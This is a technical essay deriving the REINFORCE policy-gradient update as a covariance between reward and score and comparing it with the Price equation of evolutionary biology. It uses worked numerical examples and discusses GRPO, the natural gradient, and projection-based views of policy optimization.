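# The REINFORCE policy gradient as a covariance between reward and score

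## What are the policy-gradient update and the Price equation?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number rating the outcome of each one, and adjusts itself so that the number tends to go up. REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992, is a very simple method for doing this. The larger the number, the more it raises the probability of the action that came before it. Developers now train large language models with close relatives of that rule. The Price equation comes from evolutionary biology and describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. George Price, a former chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published it in 1970.

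On average, the REINFORCE update is a covariance between reward and score, and the part of Price's equation that describes selection is also a covariance. This similarity might reveal something about learning, or it might be an algebraic coincidence, and it is hard to judge which without seeing both formulas.

### The REINFORCE update

A policy is a probability distribution over actions in a given situation. Adjustable numbers, the parameters, fix that distribution; θ stands for all of them together, and π(a) for the probability of action a. After the action comes a reward R. Chance may play a part in the reward, so r(a) stands for the average reward that follows action a. The policy's expected reward is then

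J = Σ π(a) r(a)

with the sum running over all actions. J depends on θ through π, and the aim of training is to raise it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, chose this objective for networks whose units produce random outputs.

The obvious way to raise J is to follow its gradient ∇J, the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the parameters. Only the probabilities depend on θ, since the rewards r(a) belong to the task, so

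∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

As it stands this is of little use when training can try only one action at a time. Sampling from the policy estimates averages in which each action counts in proportion to its probability, and the sum above has no such weights. The calculus of logarithms supplies them. Since ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), it follows that ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a), and substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a) = E[R ∇ log π(a)]

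where E means the average over actions that the policy itself produces. This is the log-derivative step. It requires every action to have a probability above zero. From the reward it requires nothing except the value: nobody has to differentiate the reward, or even know how it comes about, and a compiler's verdict on a piece of code will do.

The vector ∇ log π(a) is the score of action a. It is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the log-probability of a fastest. Williams's own term was "characteristic eligibility"; Cevher (2025), in *Policy Gradient I*, uses the name "score function", which is now common. REINFORCE draws an action, multiplies its score by the reward, and adds a small multiple of the result to the parameters:

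θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a)

with α a small positive step size. Williams allowed for one more ingredient, a number to subtract from the reward beforehand (the baseline), and the method's name is an acronym for the whole recipe: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". He proved that if all parameters share one step size, the average update is exactly α∇J.

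That theorem describes the average update, and any single update can point in a quite different direction. With small steps, though, the noise tends to average out. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) ran the rule on two actions that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.05, the policy came to concentrate on the better action.

### A policy with three actions

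Suppose a policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the actions earn fixed rewards of 1, 2 and 4. The reward has a mean of 1.9, a variance of 1.29 and a standard deviation of 1.136. The policy can improve a lot because it chooses the worst action half the time.

Let the parameters be three numbers, one per action, that the softmax function turns into probabilities. These numbers are the logits. Writing θ(a) for the logit of action a,

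π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b)

with the sum running over all three actions b. Taking logarithms gives log π(a) = θ(a) − log Σ exp θ(b). Now differentiate with respect to the logit of some action c. The term θ(a) contributes 1 if c is the chosen action and 0 if it is not, while the logarithm of the sum contributes −π(c). The score is therefore the one-hot vector of the chosen action (a 1 in its place and 0 everywhere else) minus the vector of probabilities. For action C that is (0, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8).

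| Action | Probability | Reward | Score | Reward × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−1.0, 1.4, −0.4) |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−2.0, −1.2, 3.2) |
| Average under the policy | | 1.9 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) |

The scores average to zero. The last column shows that the update from a single draw can go the wrong way. When action A is drawn, the update raises A's logit because every reward here is positive, even though A is the worst action. Averaged over many draws, the update moves probability away from A. One step along that average, with a step size of 0.1, raises the mean reward from 1.9 to about 1.938.

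### Whole answers as actions

A language model answering a prompt fits the same scheme if the whole answer is treated as a single action. The prompt is the situation and the model's weights are the parameters. The answer is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and its score is the sum of their scores. Williams had already worked out this case, in which several steps lead to one reward at the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the bandit view, as opposed to treating each token as its own action. A grader supplies the reward. The one DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used fixed rules to check the final answers to mathematics problems and tested programs on prepared cases. There are far too many possible answers to list, so training samples a group of several for each prompt. Group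 relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares answers only within their group. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result where plain REINFORCE uses R. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. GRPO also separately limits how far the policy can move. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for language models, although its own experiments leave out the division.

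### The Price equation

The covariance of two quantities x and y measures how they vary together. Take the deviation of each from its mean, multiply the two deviations, and average the products; multiplied out, this is

Cov(x, y) = E[xy] − E[x] E[y]

The covariance of x and y is positive when above-average values of x tend to go with above-average values of y, and negative when they tend to go with below-average ones. If y is a vector, as the score is, the covariance is also a vector, with one number for each component of y.

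In Price's equation one of the two quantities is fitness, the factor by which a type's numbers multiply from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, divides that factor by the population mean, so w always averages 1. Let z be the value of some trait in a parent, and Δz the amount by which its offspring differ from it on average. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the change in the population's mean trait is

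ΔE[z] = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

Cov(w, z) is the selection term, which raises the mean when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E[w Δz] is the transmission term. It measures how offspring differ systematically from their parents, weighted by each parent's fitness.

In the proof, type i makes up a share q of the parents and its descendants make up a share q′ of the offspring, so its relative fitness is w = q′/q. The offspring's mean trait is the sum of q′(z + Δz) over all types, which equals the sum of qw(z + Δz), or E[wz] + E[w Δz]. Subtracting the parents' mean, E[z], gives the change in the mean trait, E[wz] − E[z] + E[w Δz]. Because E[w] = 1, the first two terms equal E[wz] − E[w] E[z], which is the covariance of w and z. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions, and that predicting what a real population will do requires a further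 model of what determines fitness and inheritance.

The Price equation can be illustrated with four plants that self-fertilize, so each offspring has one parent. Their heights z are 8, 9, 10 and 11 centimetres, with a mean of 9.5. They leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring, a mean of 2, so their relative fitnesses w are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. If every offspring grows exactly as tall as its parent, the eight offspring average 10.125 centimetres. The rise of 0.625 is the selection term, the covariance of relative fitness and height, E[wz] − E[w]E[z] = 10.125 − 9.5. If instead the offspring of the tallest plant grow half a centimetre shorter than their parent, the selection term stays at 0.625, but the transmission term becomes 2 × (−0.5) / 4 = −0.25, and the mean rises by only 0.375.

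In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) wrote the selection term for gene frequencies as the covariance between a parent's number of offspring and the frequency of a gene in that parent, divided by the mean number of offspring. Dividing by the mean converts the number of offspring to relative fitness. He also gave the transmission term, which he observed averages to zero when the shuffling of genes in reproduction is random with respect to the gene in question. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (LaGatta, 2022) recounts that Price, in two 1972 papers, described the terms as selective and environmental change and extended the mathematics to populations with several levels and to continuous time.

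The covariance had appeared once before, in dairy farming. Little was known about why farmers removed particular cows from their herds, so the usual formula for predicting genetic improvement was unreliable. Robertson, in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle* (1966), pointed out that breeders could estimate the improvement directly from the covariance alone, taken across groups of offspring, between a group's relative survival and its average for the trait.

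Price thought his equation applied to more than genes. His example was a university course that students pass or fail partly according to IQ. If the course leaves IQ unchanged, the selection term alone gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If the course changes IQ, the transmission term accounts for the rest. He thought the covariance form had no advantage for numerical calculation but helped a great deal in reasoning about evolution and building models of it.

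One can ask the same of REINFORCE, where the corresponding identity is

E[R ∇ log π(a)] = Cov(R, ∇ log π(a))

The left side is the average update, ignoring the step size. On the right side, reward replaces relative fitness in the Price equation, and the score replaces the trait. If the identity holds, the covariance between reward and score in the three-action example must equal (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42).

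## Why is the expected update a covariance?

The expected update equals the covariance between reward and score because a policy's probabilities add up to 1 whatever its parameters are. A parameter change that makes one action more likely must make others less likely, so the scores average to zero under the policy.

1. For every value of θ, Σ π(a) = 1.
2. The gradient of a constant is zero, so Σ ∇π(a) = 0.
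3. The log-derivative step gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a). Substituting, Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = 0, which means that E[∇ log π(a)] = 0. The score has mean zero.
4. By the definition of covariance, Cov(R, ∇ log π(a)) = E[R ∇ log π(a)] − E[R] E[∇ log π(a)].
5. The last term is zero by step 3, however large the mean reward, so E[R ∇ log π(a)] = Cov(R, ∇ log π(a)).

The mean of the product of two quantities equals their covariance when either has mean zero, and the score always does. The proof assumes nothing about the reward, which can be noisy, discontinuous or negative.

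Step 2 moves the gradient inside the sum, which is valid for a finite list of actions but can fail for a continuous range. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a standard counterexample. Let the action be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, and let the reward be that number. The mean reward is θ/2, so its gradient is 1/2. The density is 1/θ, so every action has the same score, −1/θ, and the mean score is not zero. Reward times score averages −1/2, so REINFORCE would lower θ when it should raise it. The covariance between reward and score is 0 because the score is constant. Step 2 fails here because raising θ extends the range and makes new actions possible, whereas a softmax over a fixed list of actions keeps the same possible actions.

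Step 3 also assumes that the actions come from the same policy whose score appears in the formula. If the actions in the three-action example had come from a policy that chose A, B and C equally often, the scores would average (−0.17, 0.03, 0.13) instead of zero. The assumption can also fail when training language models. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that one program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. Weighting each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities brings the mean score back to zero. However, developers often cap or clip that ratio to limit noise, which makes the mean nonzero again, and the identity fails. Han and Hu therefore estimate the covariance itself instead of the average product of reward and score.

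### The covariance for three actions

A softmax score is a one-hot vector minus the probabilities, and subtracting a constant has no effect on a covariance. The update's entry for an action c is therefore the covariance between the reward and a variable that equals 1 when the policy chooses c and 0 otherwise:

Cov = π(c) r(c) − π(c) E[R] = π(c) (r(c) − E[R])

With a mean reward of 1.9, the three entries are

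- A: 0.5 × (1 − 1.9) = −0.45
- B: 0.3 × (2 − 1.9) = 0.03
- C: 0.2 × (4 − 1.9) = 0.42

which is the average that the table of scores gave. Action B earns twice as much as A and still gets almost no push, because it is barely better than the policy's average. C gets less than its large advantage would suggest because the policy seldom tries it. Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same formula for tasks with many situations, where each entry also carries a weight for how often the policy meets the situation.

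Biologists also write selection in this form. *The Price equation program* (2018) writes the selection term as a sum over types of population share times excess fitness times trait value, where excess fitness is the type's fitness minus the mean. If the trait is 1 for one type and 0 for all others, the sum reduces to that type's share times its excess fitness. In biology this product is the change in the type's share, whereas REINFORCE adds the corresponding product to a logit.

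### Sequences of actions

Many tasks need a series of actions. Let s be the situation at some step, usually called the state, and let the return be the total reward of the whole sequence. As with the tokens of an answer, the score of a sequence is the sum of the scores of its actions. The environment's own transition probabilities contribute nothing to it, because they do not depend on θ. The five steps then go through with whole sequences in place of single actions:

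∇J = Cov(return, Σ ∇ log π(a | s))

with the sum running over the steps of the sequence. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each new token is an action.

One can also take the covariance separately in each state. The probabilities of the next action add up to 1 in every state, so the score has mean zero in every state and not merely overall. Write Q(s, a) for the return to expect after action a in state s. Then

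∇J = E[ Σ Cov(Q(s, a), ∇ log π(a | s), within s) ]

where each covariance runs over the actions available in that one state. Han and Hu prove that the two forms agree for language models, whose reward arrives only at the end.

A two-token example can check that a logit's covariance over whole answers equals its covariance within a state, weighted by the probability of reaching that state. Each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, only the answer 11 earns a reward of 1, and each state has a single logit for writing a 1. That logit's score is 0.5 after a 1 and −0.5 after a 0. Over whole answers, the covariance for the first token's logit is 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125, since a quarter of the answers earn the reward. Within the first state, the expected return is 0.5 after a 1 and 0 after a 0, so its covariance with the score is also 0.125. For the second token after an initial 1, the covariance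 within the state is 0.25, but the model reaches that state only half the time, so the weighted covariance is 0.125.

When there are many states, only the variation in reward within each state affects the expected update. The covariance over a mixed population is the sum of two parts, the average covariance within the groups and the covariance between the groups' means. Here the groups are states, and the second part is zero because the mean score is zero in every state. Suppose half of all prompts gave 10 extra points of reward for every answer, and the three-action policy behaved identically on all prompts. The variance of the reward would rise from 1.29 to 26.29, but the covariance would still be (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42). In biology, the part between groups can be nonzero. A group of plants that is taller on average may also leave more offspring on average, and Price's covariance then includes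 the difference between groups.

Rewards from earlier in a sequence drop out for a similar reason. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that these rewards are already fixed when the policy picks an action, and a fixed number times a score with mean zero averages zero, so only the reward still to come can contribute. In practice nobody knows Q exactly, and estimating it for a language model would mean learning to predict the final reward from every partial answer. Many methods avoid this by multiplying the whole answer's reward by the summed score, which is noisier but has the same average.

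### Population, fitness and trait

The identity is older than its use on language models. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* traces it to a 1996 book by Georg Pflug, and the estimator behind REINFORCE to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing nuclear reactors. Neuroscientists have also used covariances as learning rules. In *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, Loewenstein (2008) studied synapses whose strength changes with the covariance of reward and neural activity.

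To read the identity as Price's equation, we take the population to be the actions that the policy might take, each with a share equal to its probability. The population cannot consist of policies, because REINFORCE keeps only one parameter vector. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) instead starts from a population of alternative parameter vectors. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a population of prompt-answer pairs, which is close to the choice here, but defines fitness as the factor by which a training step multiplies a pair's probability, rather than as the reward.

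| | Price's equation | The REINFORCE identity | Soubki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Parents | Actions the policy might take | Pairs of prompt and answer |
| Share of each type | Its frequency | Its probability, π(a) | Its probability |
| Fitness | Offspring relative to the mean | Reward | Probability after a step divided by probability before |
| Trait | Any measurable property | Score | Any property that a rule can grade |
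| What the covariance equals | Change in the mean trait through selection | Average change in the parameters, per unit of step size | Change in the mean trait through selection |

The right-hand column is Price's equation exactly. The middle column is looser, and the awkward entries are fitness and trait.

Fitness is a ratio of head counts, as in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), so it cannot be negative, but a reward can. Subtracting 5 from every reward in the three-action example gives −4, −3 and −1 and leaves the covariance with the score unchanged. But dividing these rewards by their mean, now −3.1, gives relative fitnesses of 1.29, 0.97 and 0.32, which makes the worst action the fittest. Adding a constant to make every reward positive corrects the sign, but the constant is arbitrary and affects relative fitness. With rewards of 1, 2 and 4, action C is four times as fit as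 A; with 101, 102 and 104, the two are nearly equally fit, although the expected update is the same in both cases.

The continuous-time version of Price's equation offers a better counterpart to reward. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) defines a type's fitness in that version as its growth rate, which is the rate of change of its numbers divided by those numbers. This rate is negative for a type in decline. Adding the same amount to every type's growth rate doesn't change their shares of the population, just as adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update. So reward looks more like a growth rate than a count of offspring.

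The score is an odder choice of trait than height because an action's score depends on the probabilities of all the actions, while a plant's height can be measured without reference to other plants. After one average step with a step size of 0.1, the score of action C moves from (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) to about (−0.484, −0.305, 0.789), even though the action is the same. The mean score stays at zero. If we treat the score as a trait that can change between generations, and use the ratio of new to old probability as fitness, Price's selection term is about (−0.016, 0.005, 0.011) and the transmission term cancels it exactly. This happens at every step, so the changes in the parameters accumulate, but selection never raises the mean score in the way that it can raise the mean height of plants.

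One solution is to keep using the old score after the step. The transmission term is then zero, and the mean of the frozen score changes by the selection term. Soubki and colleagues had a related problem when they measured traits inside a language model, because training can change the measurement itself. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that each answer's measured value stayed the same.

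### The neural tangent covariance

Comparisons between neural networks and Price's equation sometimes use another quantity with a confusingly similar name. Let f and g be two numbers that depend on a network's parameters, for instance the probability of a certain answer and the accuracy on a test. Their neural tangent covariance is the dot product of their gradients:

ntcov(f, g) = ∇f · ∇g

If training moves the parameters a small step α along ∇g, f changes by about α times this number. If the number is positive, training to raise g also raises f.

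The name makes sense by analogy with genetics, even though there is no average over actions here and no mean to subtract. To a first approximation, the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness is the gradient of the trait with respect to the genes, times the covariance matrix of the genes, times the gradient of fitness. Replacing the genes with parameters and the covariance matrix with the identity matrix leaves the dot product of the gradients of f and g. This is roughly the covariance that f and g would have across an imaginary population of networks, with parameters scattered slightly and independently around the current values, divided by the variance of that scatter. The covariance in REINFORCE is instead taken over the actions of a single network.

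The two meet when g is the expected reward J. Its gradient is the covariance between reward and score, and since ∇f is the same for every action it can move inside:

ntcov(f, J) = ∇f · Cov(R, ∇ log π(a)) = Cov(R, ∇f · ∇ log π(a))

The right-hand side is the covariance, over actions, between an action's reward and the effect on f of a small step that makes that action more likely. If g is instead something like the error on a fixed set of labelled images, the dot product is still defined, but there may be no sampled actions or rewards from which to compute a covariance.

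In the three-action example, let f be the probability of action C. Its gradient is 0.2 × (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) = (−0.1, −0.06, 0.16), and the dot product with the expected update (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) is 0.1104. This equals the covariance between the rewards 1, 2 and 4 and the effects on f of making A, B or C more likely, which are −0.064, −0.024 and 0.196. A step size of 0.1 should therefore raise the probability of C by about 0.0110, and the actual rise is 0.0112. For action B the dot product is 0.0486, almost half the figure for C, even though B's entry in the update is only a fourteenth of C's. Most of B's gain comes from the fall in A's logit, which raises the probabilities of both other actions.

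## How closely does the update match the Price equation?

The REINFORCE update contains Price's selection term, but it adds this covariance to the policy's parameters, whereas selection adds it to the mean of a trait. How much the policy then changes depends on how the parameters control it. The REINFORCE identity has no counterpart to Price's transmission term.

### Three steps from the same policy

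There are at least three ways to take one step from the three-action policy, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 4:

- Selection treats reward as fitness and multiplies each probability by the action's reward divided by the mean reward.
- REINFORCE adds the covariance (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) to the logits. A step size of 1/1.9 puts the rewards on the same scale as relative fitness.
- The natural gradient uses the same step size but first multiplies the covariance by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is the covariance matrix of the score.

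| | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.90 |
| Selection | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 2.58 |
| REINFORCE | 0.416 | 0.321 | 0.263 | 2.11 |
| Natural gradient | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.490 | 2.73 |

REINFORCE achieves less than a third of the gain from selection because it moves the mean of the old scores less far from zero. A softmax score is a one-hot vector minus the old probabilities, so the mean of the old scores after the step is the new probabilities minus the old ones. This difference is (−0.237, 0.016, 0.221) under selection, which is exactly the covariance divided by 1.9, and (−0.084, 0.021, 0.063) under REINFORCE.

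The Fisher matrix explains the gap. A small parameter change Δθ multiplies the probability of each action by about 1 + s · Δθ, where s is the action's score. The mean of the old scores therefore moves by about E[s (s · Δθ)], which equals FΔθ, with F = E[s sᵀ] the Fisher matrix. The three steps move the mean score as follows:

- Selection: Cov(R, s) / E[R], exactly
- REINFORCE: about α F Cov(R, s)
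- Natural gradient: about α F F⁻¹ Cov(R, s) = α Cov(R, s)

For a softmax, F has π(a)(1 − π(a)) on its diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere. Its rows here are (0.25, −0.15, −0.10), (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) and (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16). Multiplying it by the covariance and dividing by 1.9 gives (−0.084, 0.026, 0.058), close to the actual movement under REINFORCE. (Strictly, this matrix has no inverse, because adding the same number to all three logits leaves the policy unchanged. A pseudo-inverse ignores that direction.)

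The natural gradient cancels F, so for this policy each logit rises by the step size times the action's advantage over the mean, up to a constant that has no effect. The advantages are −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. Selection multiplies each probability by 1 + advantage/1.9, while the natural gradient multiplies it by exp(advantage/1.9) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For small steps the two factors are nearly equal. With a tenth of the step size, and selection weakened to match, selection raises the mean reward by 0.068, the natural gradient by 0.070 and REINFORCE by 0.020.

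With the full step, the exponential favours C so strongly that B loses probability, even though B was better than average at the start. The step is still selection, with exp(reward/1.9) as fitness, as expected if reward is a growth rate. This fitness is never negative, and adding a constant to every reward leaves relative fitness unchanged.

REINFORCE also depends on how the parameters are scaled, which is arbitrary. If the logits were twice the parameters instead of equal to them, the gradient would double. Each parameter change would also have twice the effect on the logits, so the same step size would move them four times as far. One REINFORCE step would then raise the mean reward to 2.78 instead of 2.11. The natural-gradient step would still give 2.73, and the result of selection wouldn't change either, because selection involves no parameters.

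### Policies that cannot move freely

A softmax with one logit per action can represent any probabilities above zero. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so training usually cannot change the probability of one answer without affecting others. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) proved in *Conjugate Natural Selection* that the natural gradient is then the best available approximation to the replicator equation, a model of continuous selection in which each type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness. Among all the directions in which the parameters can move, the natural gradient minimizes the average squared difference between the actual growth rates and those the equation gives. Earlier work had shown that the two agree exactly for policies that can represent every distribution, or for particular families of distributions.

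Suppose B and C share a parameter that raises both their logits equally, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 2. The replicator equation gives A, B and C growth rates equal to their advantages, −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. The natural gradient gives them −0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because 0.9 is the average advantage of B and C, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of C rises at a rate of 0.18, although the covariance between choosing C and reward is 0.42.

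The natural gradient still moves the mean of the old score at the rate that selection predicts. The score for the shared parameter is −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Its covariance with reward is 0.45, and its mean rises at that rate as A loses probability. Raab and colleagues proved that this holds for every weighted sum of scores. For other traits, such as whether an answer is C, the selection term can give the wrong rate.

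The natural gradient takes a lot of computation in large networks, since the computation needed to invert the Fisher matrix grows faster than the square of the number of parameters. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Omidshafiei, Hennes and colleagues (2019) proposed NeuRD, which needs less computation because it corrects only for the Fisher matrix of the logits and uses the ordinary gradient for the rest of the network. They were concerned that REINFORCE is slow to raise the probability of good actions that the policy seldom takes, because it changes a logit by the action's advantage times its probability. In the replicator equation, an action's growth rate is just its advantage.

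The difference can be large. If the three-action policy had probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the growth rate of C would be 2.58 under the replicator equation but only about 0.09 under REINFORCE. This difference matters most when an action that was once poor becomes good. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested such changes in a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed twice during training. The average policy approached equilibrium in every phase under NeuRD, but levelled off further from equilibrium under the ordinary policy gradient.

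Results were mixed on 3D video-game tasks with fixed rules. In a task that rewarded choosing the object not seen in the previous room, NeuRD scored 48.9, while IMPALA, an existing agent that used the ordinary policy gradient, scored 7.3. In a laser-tag game with three opponents, NeuRD scored 0 and IMPALA scored 19.1. So following selection more closely can help a policy adapt, but it doesn't reliably produce a better policy.

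### Reweighting and projection

Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, split REINFORCE into two operations. The improvement operation multiplies the probability of each sequence of actions and outcomes by its return, then divides by the mean return. The projection operation looks for the closest policy that the model can express. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reweighted distribution μ,

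KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(a) log(μ(a)/π(a))

which is zero when the two are the same. Improvement is selection, with return as fitness, and it requires positive returns. The gain in mean reward from improvement is Price's selection term with reward as the trait as well.

REINFORCE takes one gradient step from the current policy towards the reweighted distribution, rather than completing the projection. The gradient of −KL(μ‖π) at the current policy is Σ μ(a) ∇ log π(a), and substituting μ(a) = π(a) r(a) / E[R] turns this into the REINFORCE update divided by the mean reward. In the three-action example, REINFORCE with a step size of 1/1.9 is therefore a gradient descent step of size 1 on the KL divergence, and it reduces the divergence from 0.161 to 0.072. Repeated steps towards the same target would eventually reach the selection result, since this policy can represent it.

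Ghosh and colleagues proved that even a partial projection does not lower the mean reward. With a single situation and positive rewards, the new mean reward is at least the old one multiplied by (1 + the reduction in KL divergence). In the example, this lower bound is 2.07 and the actual new mean reward is 2.11.

Even a complete projection can lose part of the improvement from selection. When B and C share a parameter, the policy cannot represent the selection result (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). The nearest policy it can represent is (0.263, 0.442, 0.295), which has a mean reward of 2.33 instead of 2.58. Projection acts like inheritance here, because it determines how much of the improvement carries over to the next policy.

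An improvement may also fail to carry over because it came from luck. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Reweighting by return keeps only the cases with reward 2, as if the environment's odds had changed. But the policy controls only the choice of action, so after projection the mean reward is still 1. Breeders face a similar problem when a cow gives more milk because of good pasture, since her calves don't inherit that advantage.

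Other training methods also combine an improvement rule with a projection. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) lists several such rules. The methods below are maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). τ controls how strongly the rule favours high rewards, and is 1.9 in the example.

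| Method | The target is proportional to | Target in the three-action example |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | π(a) r(a) | (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) |
| MPO and AWR | π(a) exp(r(a)/τ) | (0.253, 0.257, 0.490) |
| PPO | exp(r(a)/τ) | (0.133, 0.224, 0.643) |

The target for MPO and AWR is the policy that the natural-gradient step produces. PPO's target is the least like selection, because it leaves out the current probabilities. In a biological population, a type's share of the next generation depends on how many of the parents were of that type. Under PPO, two actions with the same reward get the same target probability even if one was common and the other rare. PPO's clipping then limits how far the policy moves towards that target.

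Stronger selection can lead to a worse policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained a policy to cross a grid of four rooms, with parameters shared across locations. They raised the action values to a power before reweighting, which favours the best actions more heavily. This sped up learning at first, but with the usual projection the policy settled on a suboptimal route. Projecting with a different measure of divergence, matched to the power, avoided the problem, as did gradually returning the power to 1.

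### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank connects Price's equation to learning by a different route, through a formula meant to cover both natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the force in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, and the noise ξ has a mean of zero.

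The derivation begins with a population of parameter vectors, each with its own share and fitness. If f is the slope of a straight line fitted to relative fitness as a function of the parameters, and M is the covariance matrix of the parameters, then the selection term, Cov(w, θ), equals M f. In the example of the four plants, height takes the place of a parameter. The heights have a variance of 1.25, and relative fitness rises by 0.5 per centimetre on the fitted line, so the selection term is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Frank writes Price's transmission term as b and adds ξ for chance.

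REINFORCE has a single parameter vector rather than a population, so matching it to the Price equation takes a further step. Frank lets the population concentrate around its mean, which turns the fitted slopes into gradients but also shrinks the covariance matrix of the parameters, and therefore the selection term, to zero. Frank therefore replaces the covariance matrix with a metric that the algorithm's designer chooses. This metric is the step size times the identity matrix for ordinary gradient ascent, and the inverse Fisher matrix for the natural gradient.

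Frank argues that a population affects the update only through quantities such as M, f and b, so their source does not matter. That is true of the formula, but Price's equation no longer determines M. If Price's equation is applied literally to a population of one parameter vector, the selection term is zero and the whole update is in the transmission term. Frank describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis", which raises the question of whether it explains anything about learning.

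In this scheme, REINFORCE has ∇J as its force, the step size times the identity matrix as its metric, and no bias. Its noise comes from the random choice of actions. The covariance between reward and score equals the force, whereas Price's covariance equals the metric times the force.

The update does match the Price equation when the trait is the score instead of the parameters. The metric is then the Fisher matrix, and the slope from regressing reward on the score is the natural gradient. Their product is the covariance between reward and score, which is the ordinary gradient. A biologist would therefore call the natural gradient the force of selection on the score, and REINFORCE updates the parameters by adding the response to that force.

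An actual population of policies could also produce the REINFORCE update. If many policies lie scattered around θ, with a small variance σ² in each parameter and no correlation between parameters, and each reproduces in proportion to its expected reward, then selection moves their mean parameter vector by about σ² ∇J / J. This is an average REINFORCE step with α = σ²/J. In the three-action example, a step size of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14 in each logit. Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that Frank discusses, work roughly this way. They test a sample of parameter vectors around the current one and move towards those that do well.

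### What could fill the transmission term?

If the trait is the score, the transmission term is either zero or cancels the selection term. Projection, momentum and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy are more interesting candidates for the transmission term.

If reward is treated as fitness, projection can be written as the transmission term of the Price equation. In the example with the shared parameter, selection raises the mean reward by 0.68 and projection lowers it by 0.25. To express that loss in Price's form, suppose that 30% of C's offspring are B. C's offspring then earn 0.6 less than their parent on average, and weighting by C's share after selection gives 0.421 × (−0.6) = −0.25. This resembles mutation, but the family tree is invented, since no action in training descends from another, and other trees would give the same total.

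The loss also disappears if fitness is the factor by which each probability actually changes, as Price's definition requires. That factor is 0.53 for A and 1.47 for both B and C. Its covariance with reward is 0.43, which is the whole change in mean reward, so the transmission term is zero. Frank defines fitness the same way. When a constraint stops frequencies from following performance, fitness still describes the actual change but no longer equals relative performance. Projection is therefore better described as the reason reward and fitness differ, and it resembles inheritance only if the two are treated as equal.

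Momentum adds part of the previous updates to the current one. In the version that Frank analyses, the parameters move along a running average of gradients,

m = (1 − u) × current gradient + u × previous m

where u is between 0 and 1. With u = 0.9, nine tenths of the weight is on the past. Frank assigns that part to the bias b, the counterpart of transmission. This works for a population of policies, since momentum can shift every policy's parameters by the same amount whatever its current fitness. For a population of actions it works less well, because momentum doesn't turn one action into another. It changes their probabilities, and so their fitness. The running average also consists of earlier covariances between reward and score, which makes momentum a delayed effect of selection more than a separate process of inheritance.

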